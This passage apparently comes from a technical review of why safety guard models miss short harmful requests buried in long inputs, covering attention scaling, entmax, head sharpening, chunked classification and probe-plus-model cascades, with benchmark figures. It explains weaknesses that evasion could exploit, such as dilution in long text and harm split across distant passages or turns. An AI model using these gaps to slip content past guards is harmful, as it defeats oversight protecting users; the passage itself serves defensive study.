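If the multiplier becomes negligible compared with $\Lambda$ as the input grows, the two highest weights become indistinguishable. If it grows much faster than $\Lambda$, the top token gets all the attention weight. When all filler trails the top token by the same gap $g$, $\Lambda$ is $\ln n / g$, so the multiplier has to grow in proportion to $\ln n$. With normally distributed logits, the top token's lead over a typical token also grows with $n$, so a smaller power of $\ln n$ is enough. If other tokens' logits get closer to the highest one as the input grows, the power has to be larger.

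For a gap of 5.69 and 32,768 tokens, $\Lambda$ is 1.8. Adding one token only 0.1 behind the top one would raise it to 6.9. This makes $\Lambda$ a somewhat awkward guide for a guard, because the near-tied token may belong to the same harmful request, in which case the guard doesn't need to separate the two.

Hayase and Karakida also measured the best power in real models. On texts longer than its training window of 8,192 tokens, Qwen-7B-Chat predicted best with a power of 2 to 2.5, whereas its built-in scaling uses 1. When they repeated Nakanishi's experiment with a 124-million-parameter model, a power of 0.4 to 0.5 best fitted the learned multipliers. But their formula left out the constant $b$ that Nakanishi had included, and over a short range of lengths, a logarithm plus a constant looks much like a logarithm raised to a lower power.

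The choice of power makes a big difference at guard-model lengths. In the table, the needle token has a gap of 5.69, which gives it 54% of the weight at 256 tokens. Each multiplier is 1 at 256 tokens and grows with the given power of $\ln n$. The last column assumes that one filler token has a logit 0.5 above the needle's.

| Power of $\ln n$ | Multiplier at 32,768 tokens | Needle weight at 32,768 tokens | Weight of a filler token 0.5 higher, relative to the needle |
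|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary softmax) | 1.00 | 0.9% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 7% | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.87 | 57% | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 3.52 | over 99.9% | 5.8 times |

### Why entmax can give exact zeros

Softmax weights maximise the average logit $\sum_j p_j e_j$ plus the entropy $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, which is larger when the weight is more spread out. The derivative of $-p \ln p$ is $-\ln p - 1$, which goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero. Giving a small enough weight to a token that had none therefore always increases this sum, however low its logit.

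The function α-entmax uses a different entropy, with a parameter $\alpha$ above 1:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

Its derivative at $p = 0$ is $1/(\alpha(\alpha-1))$, which is finite, so a token with a low enough logit isn't worth any weight at all. Solving the new problem gives

$$p_j = \left[(\alpha-1)e_j - \tau\right]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ is the threshold that makes the weights add up to one.

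Suppose the needle token, with logit $M$, has all the weight. Then $(\alpha-1)M - \tau = 1$, so $\tau = (\alpha-1)M - 1$. Another token with logit $m$ gets zero if $(\alpha-1)m \le \tau$, which means

$$M - m \ge \frac{1}{\alpha-1}$$

The required gap does not depend on the length $n$. It is 2 for $\alpha = 1.5$ and 1 for $\alpha = 2$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, entmax approaches softmax and the required gap goes to infinity.

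If all filler tokens have the same logit and $\alpha = 1.5$, a needle with a gap of only 1 still keeps at least a quarter of the weight at any length. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that $k$ needle tokens with equal logits share all the weight once their gap reaches $k^{-(\alpha-1)}/(\alpha-1)$, so several tokens need a smaller gap than one. For the 20-token request in the running example, the required gap is 0.45 with $\alpha = 1.5$. Under softmax, the same request needs a gap of 7.4 to hold even half the weight at 32,768 tokens.

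The formula for equal filler logits greatly overstates entmax's advantage over softmax, however, because a needle token needs a lead over the highest filler logit, which tends to be higher in a longer text. If filler logits are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of 32,768 is about 8 above the average, so a single needle token has to exceed the average by about 10 to take all the weight with $\alpha = 1.5$. With softmax, it would have to exceed the average by about 12 to take half the weight.

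Giving tokens exactly zero weight also risks losing the needle. If the needle's score falls below the entmax threshold, it contributes nothing to that head's output, whereas with 1% of the softmax weight it would leave a trace that later layers may be able to use, especially if its value vector is distinctive.

#### ASEntmax

With a fixed $\alpha$, entmax can become too sparse on long inputs because the range of the logits widens as tokens are added. Vasylenko and colleagues' ASEntmax multiplies the logits by $c + \beta(\ln n)^{\gamma}$ before applying entmax with $\alpha = 1.5$. Each head computes $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from the current token, and $\gamma$ can be negative, so a head can also learn to soften its attention as the input gets longer.

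They tested it in two settings. In associative recall, small four-layer models trained on sequences of only 64 tokens had to return the values associated with given keys. In the other setting, language models with 420 million parameters, trained on 2,048 tokens at a time, had to retrieve a planted item from filler. The harder version uses essays as filler. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attention | Recall, 4,096 tokens | Recall, 16,384 | Recall, 65,536 | Simple needle task, 16K | Harder needle task, 8K |
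|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 | 14.8 |
| Entmax | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 25.4 |

ASEntmax still recalled 95.3% at 1,024 times the training length. Plain entmax did worse than softmax at the two shorter lengths despite its guarantee, so the learned scaling seems to matter at least as much as the zeros. ASEntmax's advantage also varies with the task. When copying sequences 64 times the training length, Scalable-Softmax scored 95.8% and ASEntmax scored 86.6%, about the same as softmax. No method could sort lists eight times the training length.

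The harder needle task is closer to guarding than associative recall is, because the item is hidden in real prose. On this task, ASEntmax scored 99.4% at the training length, 83.2% at twice that length and 25.4% at four times. Unlike the guards, which use RoPE, all these models had no position encoding in half their heads and a penalty that grows with distance in the other half. Vasylenko and colleagues found that this combination worked best with every kind of attention they tested, including softmax.

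### Keeping only some tokens or blocks

Top-k attention is a simpler way to get weights of zero. It applies softmax to only the $k$ highest logits, so the entropy cannot exceed $\ln k$. But $k$ is fixed, and the needle gets zero weight once $k$ other tokens outscore it. In the associative recall test, a model with $k = 32$ scored 99.9% at 128 tokens, 6.2% at 256 and zero at 1,024.

Practical versions select blocks of tokens instead, which saves the computation of comparing each query with every key. Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) point out in *DashAttention* that such methods often average the softmax weights of several heads before choosing the top blocks, which reintroduces dispersion. DashAttention summarises each block of 64 tokens in one vector, uses entmax to choose a variable number of blocks, then applies softmax to the tokens inside them.

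With an 8-billion-parameter model and 16K-token inputs, DashAttention averaged 83.6% on RULER while skipping about three-quarters of the blocks. Full attention scored 85.3%, and the better of two top-k methods scored 78.9%. DashAttention therefore lost little accuracy, but the models had also trained on 16K-token inputs, so this result doesn't show whether it works on longer ones. In the small retrieval models discussed earlier, DashAttention lost most of its accuracy at four times the training length.

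Huang and colleagues also ran the DashAttention-trained model with ordinary full attention, and it scored 86.7%, slightly more than the model trained with full attention throughout. Sparse attention may therefore be useful during training even if the finished model doesn't use it.

The block summary is a weak point for rare signals because it is a weighted average of the keys in the block, and it starts training as a plain mean. A 20-token request fills at most 31% of a 64-token block, so the summary dilutes it before the selection step. This dilution doesn't get worse as the text grows.

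### When the wrong token scores highest

All of these methods depend on the needle already having a high logit. Multiplying the logits doesn't change their order, so if a filler token has a higher logit than the needle, sharpening widens the gap. Attention can also concentrate in the wrong place, as it did in some of the small retrieval models, which kept a stable entropy while attending to the wrong blocks.

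The needle doesn't have to be on top to gain from mild sharpening, though. If all logits are multiplied by $b$, the weight of token $i$ changes according to

$$\frac{d \ln p_i}{d b} = e_i - \sum_j p_j e_j$$

As attention sharpens, a token's weight rises while its logit is above the attention-weighted average logit. That average climbs towards the top logit, so every token below the top eventually loses weight.

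In an example input of 32,768 tokens, the needle token has a logit of 6, one harmless token has 7, and all others have 0. At a temperature of 1, the needle gets 1.2% of the attention weight. At 0.5 it gets 12%, because the tokens with a logit of 0 now get very little. At 0.3 the needle's share falls to 3.4%, and at 0.1 it is 0.005%, with nearly all the weight on the harmless token. Moderate sharpening can therefore help even when the ranking is slightly wrong, but strong sharpening can make a miss certain.

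How often the needle ranks near the top in a guard's attention heads has to be measured. In the largest document collections Gollapudi and colleagues used, the correct document seldom ranked first in any head, so sharpening would help little there. But tests on retrieval or next-word prediction can't establish how a safety classifier would respond.

| Method | Largest test described here | Kind of evidence |
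|---|---|---|
| Adaptive temperature | Gemma 2B, 30 algorithms | Synthetic tasks only |
| Scalable-Softmax | 420-million-parameter models | Synthetic tasks, language modelling |
| Other powers of $\ln n$ | Qwen-7B-Chat | Theory, language modelling |
| ASEntmax | 420-million-parameter models | Synthetic tasks, language modelling |
| DashAttention | 8-billion-parameter model | Language-model benchmarks |
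| Head sharpening | Six guards with 7 to 8 billion parameters | Safety classification |

### Sharpening heads in guard models

Chen and colleagues' head sharpening requires no training. It lowers the softmax temperature only in the heads that best separate needles from filler. Unlike the amplification experiment, it doesn't require the needle's location once the heads have been chosen. It also affects the queries of all tokens, not just the decision token, so it can strengthen evidence that reaches the verdict through other tokens.

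The researchers tried 12 combinations of temperature and number of heads. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of unsafe recall and precision (the fraction of flagged inputs that are unsafe). The table gives the mean F1 over the six guards for some of these combinations.

| Heads sharpened | Temperature | F1 at 256 words | F1 at 4,096 | F1 at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 82.7 | 59.8 | 40.2 |
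| 1% | 0.5 | 84.0 | 67.9 | 49.6 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 84.3 | 71.9 | 51.5 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 84.1 | 72.3 | 52.7 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 83.7 | 74.2 | 56.2 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 82.1 | 70.6 | 54.5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 79.0 | 65.8 | 48.6 |

The guards lost 42.5 points as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, and the best setting recovered 16 of those points. Sharpening just 1% of the heads gave more than half of that gain. A temperature of 0.1 did clearly worse than 0.5, as one would expect if the needle often has a high logit but not the highest.

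Attention sinks could also limit the gain. Chen and colleagues say their selection excludes sink heads, but the ratio they use compares the needle only with the filler. A head might give 10% of its weight to a 20-token needle, 50% to filler and 40% to a single sink token. Its ratio would be excellent, but if the tokens within each group had equal weights, a temperature of 0.5 would cut the needle's share to 0.3% and give the sink almost all the weight.

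#### False alarms and unreadable verdicts

A high F1 is easy to get on this benchmark because 58% of the inputs are unsafe. A guard that flagged every input would score 73, well above the 56.2 of the best sharpened setting at 32,768 words. The false positive rate is therefore needed to interpret F1.

Chen and colleagues report results for a version with routing, which chooses a setting, or none, based on input length and whether the text is a prompt or a response. They fitted the routing table on 70% of the needles and tested it on the rest. Averaged over all lengths, F1 rose from 64.9 to 76.4 and the false positive rate rose from 16.9% to 21.9%. The F1 and precision figures imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 71%.

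A lower threshold could have produced part of that improvement. If scores for safe and unsafe inputs follow normal distributions with equal spread, lowering the threshold until the false positive rate reaches 21.9% would raise recall from 53% to about 61% without any sharpening. By this rough estimate, a little over half of the gain in recall comes from better separation of safe and unsafe inputs.

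The gains were also very uneven:

| Guard | F1 without sharpening | F1 with routed sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| NemotronGuardV2 | 48.4 | 75.0 |
| NemotronGuardV3 | 53.8 | 75.6 |
| LlamaGuard3 | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 80.3 | 83.3 |
| PolyGuard | 80.8 | 82.1 |

The two Nemotron guards gained most, but they were also the only two of the six that often gave unreadable verdicts on long inputs. Sharpening may have made some of those verdicts readable rather than helped the guards find needles. Results on two other test sets, which pad long chatbot responses with Wikipedia text, support this explanation. The false positive rate fell from 26.3% to 20.4% on one and from 24.9% to 15.8% on the other. Routing never overturns an "unsafe" verdict from the first pass, so the rate could fall only if some of the earlier false alarms were unreadable outputs that became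 readable. Without the two Nemotron guards, the average F1 gain on the main benchmark is about 5 points instead of 11.5.

The improvement carries over to other kinds of text. F1 rose by 12 points with chatbot conversations as filler, 10.5 with Chinese Wikipedia and 8.6 with source code. On a set of attacks that hide harmful instructions in harmless generated text, mean recall rose from 65.0% to 75.2%. On many-shot attacks, which place a long series of harmful example dialogues before the real request, mean recall rose from 73.6% to 79.8%. Neither attack set contains safe inputs, so these two results don't measure false alarms.

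Head sharpening with routing processes 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens as a single run of the guard, because inputs that the first pass doesn't flag usually go through a second, sharpened pass. It also requires access to the model's attention, so it can't be used with guards available only through an outside provider's interface. Splitting the input into pieces works without that access and raised F1 even more, to 78.1 at 32,768 words.

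## Splitting the input and combining the verdicts

Chunking changes the input without changing the guard. A program cuts the long text into short pieces, has the guard classify each piece, and combines the verdicts. The 20-token request from the running example makes up 0.06% of a 32,768-token input, but 5.9% of a 256-word piece (about 341 tokens) and 23% of a 64-word piece. The request's share of a piece doesn't depend on how long the whole text is.

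Short pieces also keep the needle close to the decision token and fit into any guard's context window. Chunking should therefore help whether a guard misses needles because of dispersion, unfamiliar positions or truncation, so an improvement from chunking is only weak evidence about which of them caused the misses.

### Fixed windows

Chen and colleagues split each input into consecutive, non-overlapping windows, ran the guard on each one, and flagged the input if the guard flagged any window. This is max pooling applied to verdicts instead of token scores. They tried four window lengths on the six guards they had used for head sharpening. The table gives the means at 32,768 words.

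| Window in words | Windows per input | F1 | False positive rate | Unsafe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 40.2 | 16% | 29% |
| 512 | 64 | 77.5 | 34.9% | about 79% |
| 256 | 128 | 78.1 | 45.4% | about 85% |
| 128 | 256 | 77.4 | 57.7% | about 90% |
| 64 | 512 | 76.1 | 75.5% | about 95% |

The four recall figures follow from F1, the false positive rate and the benchmark's mix of 2,200 unsafe and 1,600 safe inputs. They are approximate because F1 is an average over guards.

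Chunking nearly doubles F1, but only to slightly above the 73 that a guard would score by flagging everything. The four window sizes differ by only 2 points in F1, but the shortest gives more than twice as many false alarms as the longest. Because most real traffic is harmless, 512-word windows look like a better choice than 256-word windows, even though the latter have the highest F1.

Some of the recall is also accidental, since a guard can flag an unsafe input because of a false alarm on the filler. With 512-word windows, the filler alone seems to trigger an alarm in about 24% of inputs. If it does so equally often in unsafe inputs, the guards flag the window containing the needle only about 73% of the time. That is still far better than 29%, and close to their 79% recall on 256-word inputs.

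### Choosing the window by length

On 256-word inputs, splitting slightly lowered F1, from 82.7 to between 81.5 and 81.9. The best window was 128 words for inputs of 1,024 to 16,384 words, and 256 words for the longest inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore used the same kind of routing table as for head sharpening, with window lengths in place of temperatures. The program splits a text only if the guard hasn't already flagged the whole text.

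On held-out needles, averaged over all lengths, routing raised F1 from 64.9 to 82.0, but it also raised the false positive rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. On both sets of padded chatbot responses, F1 rose by more than 20 points and the false positive rate changed much less. Recall rose on both sets of attacks. It went from 73.6% to 100% on the many-shot attacks, but these contain harmful dialogues throughout, so almost any piece would be enough to detect them. Without routing, YuFeng-XGuard gave unreadable verdicts on 88% of the many-shot inputs, so its gain there came mostly from giving readable ones.

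The gains depend a lot on the guard. Averaged over the five test sets, NemotronGuardV3's score rose by 40 points, while PolyGuard's didn't change. Routing contributes little, since one fixed window raised the average score of the six guards from 61.8 to 82.2, and the full routing table raised it to 83.6.

Routed chunking processes 1.4 times as many tokens as a single run for a 256-word input and 2.9 times as many for a 32,768-word input, because the guard may read the text twice and has to reread its instructions with every piece. Token counts probably overstate the compute needed for the second reading, which is done in pieces. Attention compares pairs of tokens, and 128 pieces contain 1/128 as many pairs as the whole text, leaving the instructions aside. The pieces can also run in parallel. The first reading, of the whole text, adds only about 0.1 points to the average score, so a developer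 short of compute could skip it.

### How false alarms add up

Every additional window is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each window errs independently with probability $p$, the false positive rate for $N$ windows is

$$F_N = 1 - (1 - F_4)(1 - p)^{N-4}$$

where $F_4$ is the rate for four windows. With 64-word windows, Chen and colleagues measured 21.8% for 4 windows and 75.5% for 512. Solving for $p$ gives 0.23% per added window. An error rate that would look excellent on short texts is therefore enough to make a guard flag three-quarters of long harmless ones.

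The constant rate is only an average, however:

| Windows of 64 words | False positive rate | Implied error per window added since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21.8% | – |
| 16 | 30.8% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 44.3% | 0.45% |
| 256 | 64.2% | 0.23% |
| 512 | 75.5% | 0.15% |

Windows evidently don't all err independently at the same rate. The figures average over six guards, and a guard that raises many false alarms soon flags almost every input as inputs get longer, after which its false alarm rate can't rise much further. Longer inputs can also contain longer safe needles, which spread over more windows, so some of the early rise may come from the needles rather than the filler.

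Splitting a text causes more false alarms. The guards flagged 14.2% of the safe 256-word inputs when given them whole and 21.8% when given them in four pieces. A fragment can lack the sentence that marks a passage as fiction, news or a warning.

Ordinary text may cause more false alarms than these figures suggest, because a set of guards had already screened the Wikipedia filler, and users' documents get no such screening. The remaining false alarms on filler must come from guards outside that set or from windows that cut and join the passages at new points.

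Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *AprielGuard*, using real chunking on less tidy material. They tested Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot. It can read only 512 tokens at a time, so they split longer inputs into overlapping pieces and used the highest score. On public benchmarks of prompts and conversations, it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 17% of harmless inputs. On records of AI agents at work, which were up to 32,000 tokens long, it caught 75% of attacks but flagged 71% of harmless records, so it hardly distinguished between them. The agent records also differ in content, which probably explains some of the increase in false alarms.

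In *LongPIBench*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the pieces given to detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in a document to redirect the model that reads it). Shorter pieces led to fewer misses but many more false alarms, and no length gave any detector a good balance between the two. Some of the detectors were very poor on long documents anyway. One flagged every clean document in the synthetic test set and another missed every attack, so the results reflect weak detectors as much as the effects of chunking.

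### Window length, thresholds and votes

Longer windows produce fewer false alarms per word. As inputs grew from 16,384 to 32,768 words, each added 512-word window raised a false alarm about 0.24% of the time, compared with 0.15% for each added 64-word window, which covers an eighth as much text. But longer windows also increase dilution. The six guards caught 79% of unsafe inputs at 256 words and 68% at 1,024. A window of several thousand words might be a better compromise for a guard whose detection rate drops little with length, such as PolyGuard, but Chen and colleagues didn't test windows above 512 words.

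Even 512-word windows produce too many false positives on the longest prompts. A million-token prompt would fill about 1,460 windows. If the false-positive rate stayed at 0.24% per window, a typical guard would flag about 98% of harmless prompts of that length.

A stricter threshold can offset the false alarms that accumulate over many windows. To keep false alarms on filler to 1% over 64 windows, a guard could wrongly flag only about one window in 6,400. If scores for filler and needle windows follow normal distributions with equal spread, a threshold this strict would cut recognition of the needle's window from about 73% to a little over a third. Raising the threshold makes sense only for a guard that separates harmful from ordinary text much better than these six do on average. The threshold also has to depend on input length, since one suited to 64 windows would make the guard needlessly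 insensitive on a single short message. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, acknowledge that their detector of planted instructions needs length-dependent thresholds.

Another option is to require two flagged windows instead of one. With 508 windows of filler and an independent error rate of 0.23% per window, this rule would reduce the false positive rate from 69% to 32%. It would also miss most short needles, because a 15-word request usually lies in a single window. Counting flagged windows works better for harm that continues for pages, such as a long violent story.

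Overlapping the windows keeps short signals from being split at a boundary. Without overlap, a boundary splits a 15-word request about 5% of the time with 256-word windows and 22% of the time with 64-word ones. If windows of $W$ words start every $S$ words, any passage of up to $W - S + 1$ words lies entirely within at least one of them. Starting a 256-word window every 128 words therefore keeps passages of up to 129 words whole, but doubles the number of windows and the computation. False alarms should less than double, because neighbouring windows share half their text and the classifier tends to make the same mistakes on both.

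Document classifiers built for other purposes combine their windows differently. The one in *CORTEX* (2026), a system for organising web text, reads 512 tokens at a time and starts a new window every 256. It averages all the window scores to rate a document's relevance to a period, but only a top share of them to rate its quality. Averaging a top share would still dilute a needle, and more so in longer texts. If the share were 10%, the needle's window would be one of about 13 averaged in a text of 128 windows, and one of about 130 in a text ten times as long. Averaging a fixed number of top windows would stop the dilution from growing with length. The classifier also keeps only a limited number of windows from the start of each document, which is fine for judging quality, but a guard that did the same would miss anything after them.

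### Harm that no single piece contains

Chunking works only if at least one piece of a harmful input looks harmful on its own. Sometimes two passages many pages apart are harmful only when read together. The guard then correctly labels every piece "safe", and no threshold, vote count or better guard can recover the connection that the split removed. Overlap helps only if both passages fit into one window.

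Conversations can have this property. Kramár and colleagues included synthetic ones in which the malicious purpose becomes clear only over several turns:

| Classifier | Single short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
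| Mean probe | 13.7% | 63.3% | 8.2% |

Flash lost less than the probes, partly because it was more likely to flag this kind of conversation. The rolling-window probe covers only ten tokens at a time, but it still caught about three-quarters of these attacks. Its windows slide over activations, which the chatbot computed from all the text up to that point. A guard that receives separate pieces of text has no access to earlier turns, so it would probably do worse, although the researchers didn't test one.

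A classifier can keep more of the connections between pieces by combining vectors instead of verdicts. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (2025) describes earlier systems that turn each 200-token piece into a vector with the language model BERT, then pass the vectors through another network to produce one label. The final network can learn that two pieces matter together, but it receives only the vectors, which may have lost a detail that looked unimportant within its own piece. According to the same paper, such systems also tend to need a lot of memory and time.

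### Guards trained on long inputs

The alternative to splitting is a guard that can read the whole text. AprielGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model from the software company ServiceNow, is one of the few guards trained on long inputs, of up to 32,000 tokens. Kasundra and colleagues tested it on 282 texts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and long message threads. They made the harmful examples by inserting unsafe statements or planted instructions at different places in harmless text.

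AprielGuard caught 96% of the long texts with unsafe content and flagged 1% of the others. Guards trained on short text caught far fewer needles at comparable lengths in the main benchmark, but the two tests are hard to compare. The long texts may have been easy, since AprielGuard did worse on short public benchmarks, where it caught 89% of the unsafe texts and flagged 11% of the others. The researchers ran no other guard on the long texts and didn't break down the results by length.

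AprielGuard caught 77% of the unsafe agent records, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 46% and Qwen3Guard in its strict setting 25%, all with a false positive rate of about 2%. But AprielGuard had also trained on agent records, so its advantage may have come from seeing similar content rather than inputs of similar length. A clean test would train the same guard twice, once on short texts and once on long ones. For activation probes, training on long inputs did improve detection, but it took 22 times as much compute.

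Asking AprielGuard to reason before its verdict made it worse on the long texts. Recall on unsafe content fell from 96% to 78%, while false alarms went from 1% to none. With roughly 140 unsafe texts, that is about 25 more misses, too many to be explained by chance. Reasoning gives a guard more chances to attend to the needle, but apparently it can also lead the guard to dismiss a needle it would otherwise have flagged.

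### A cheap detector followed by a stronger one

Running a strong model on every long input is expensive, so some systems screen inputs with a cheap detector first. Kramár and colleagues tested a combination of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash that costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The stronger model can also clear an input that looked suspicious, whereas the second reading in routed chunking can add an "unsafe" verdict but never withdraw one.

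That ability matters because chunking produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 long inputs are harmful. At the rates above, 512-word windows would flag about 79 of the harmful inputs and 34,900 harmless ones, or about 440 false alarms for each harmful input caught. On long prompts, Flash flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones and missed 6.1% of the attacks. If Flash checked every flagged input and erred at those rates, about 74 harmful inputs and 240 false alarms would remain flagged. This estimate is optimistic because text that misleads a guard is more likely than average to mislead a stronger model too. The two sets of error rates also come from different kinds of harm.

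The stronger model can read just part of the text. If it received 2,000 words around a flagged window in each 32,768-word input, it would read about 2% of all the text. It would also see more context than the guard did, which should help it recognise a quotation or fiction. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* mentions a similar arrangement for contracts, in which a simple logistic regression selects pieces for a fine-tuned language model to read. But the selection can again leave out a distant passage that changes the meaning.

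Performance also depends on how the first stage chooses which inputs to pass on. McKenzie and colleagues ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% of the conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, and leaving the rest to the probe, worked as well as running the model on all of them. But half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the two classes met in the middle of the ranking. If one input in a thousand were harmful, the middle would consist of ordinary harmless inputs, and the doubtful cases would be near the top.

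In all these designs, the first stage limits what the system can catch. In the example, 21 of the 100 harmful inputs never reach Flash. Switching to 64-word windows would reduce that to about 5, but Flash would have to check three-quarters of all harmless inputs. A first stage that judges pieces separately also misses harm that only the whole text reveals. Because the chatbot processes the whole text, a probe on its activations is a better first stage for such harm, provided the probe's pooling rule doesn't average the signal away.
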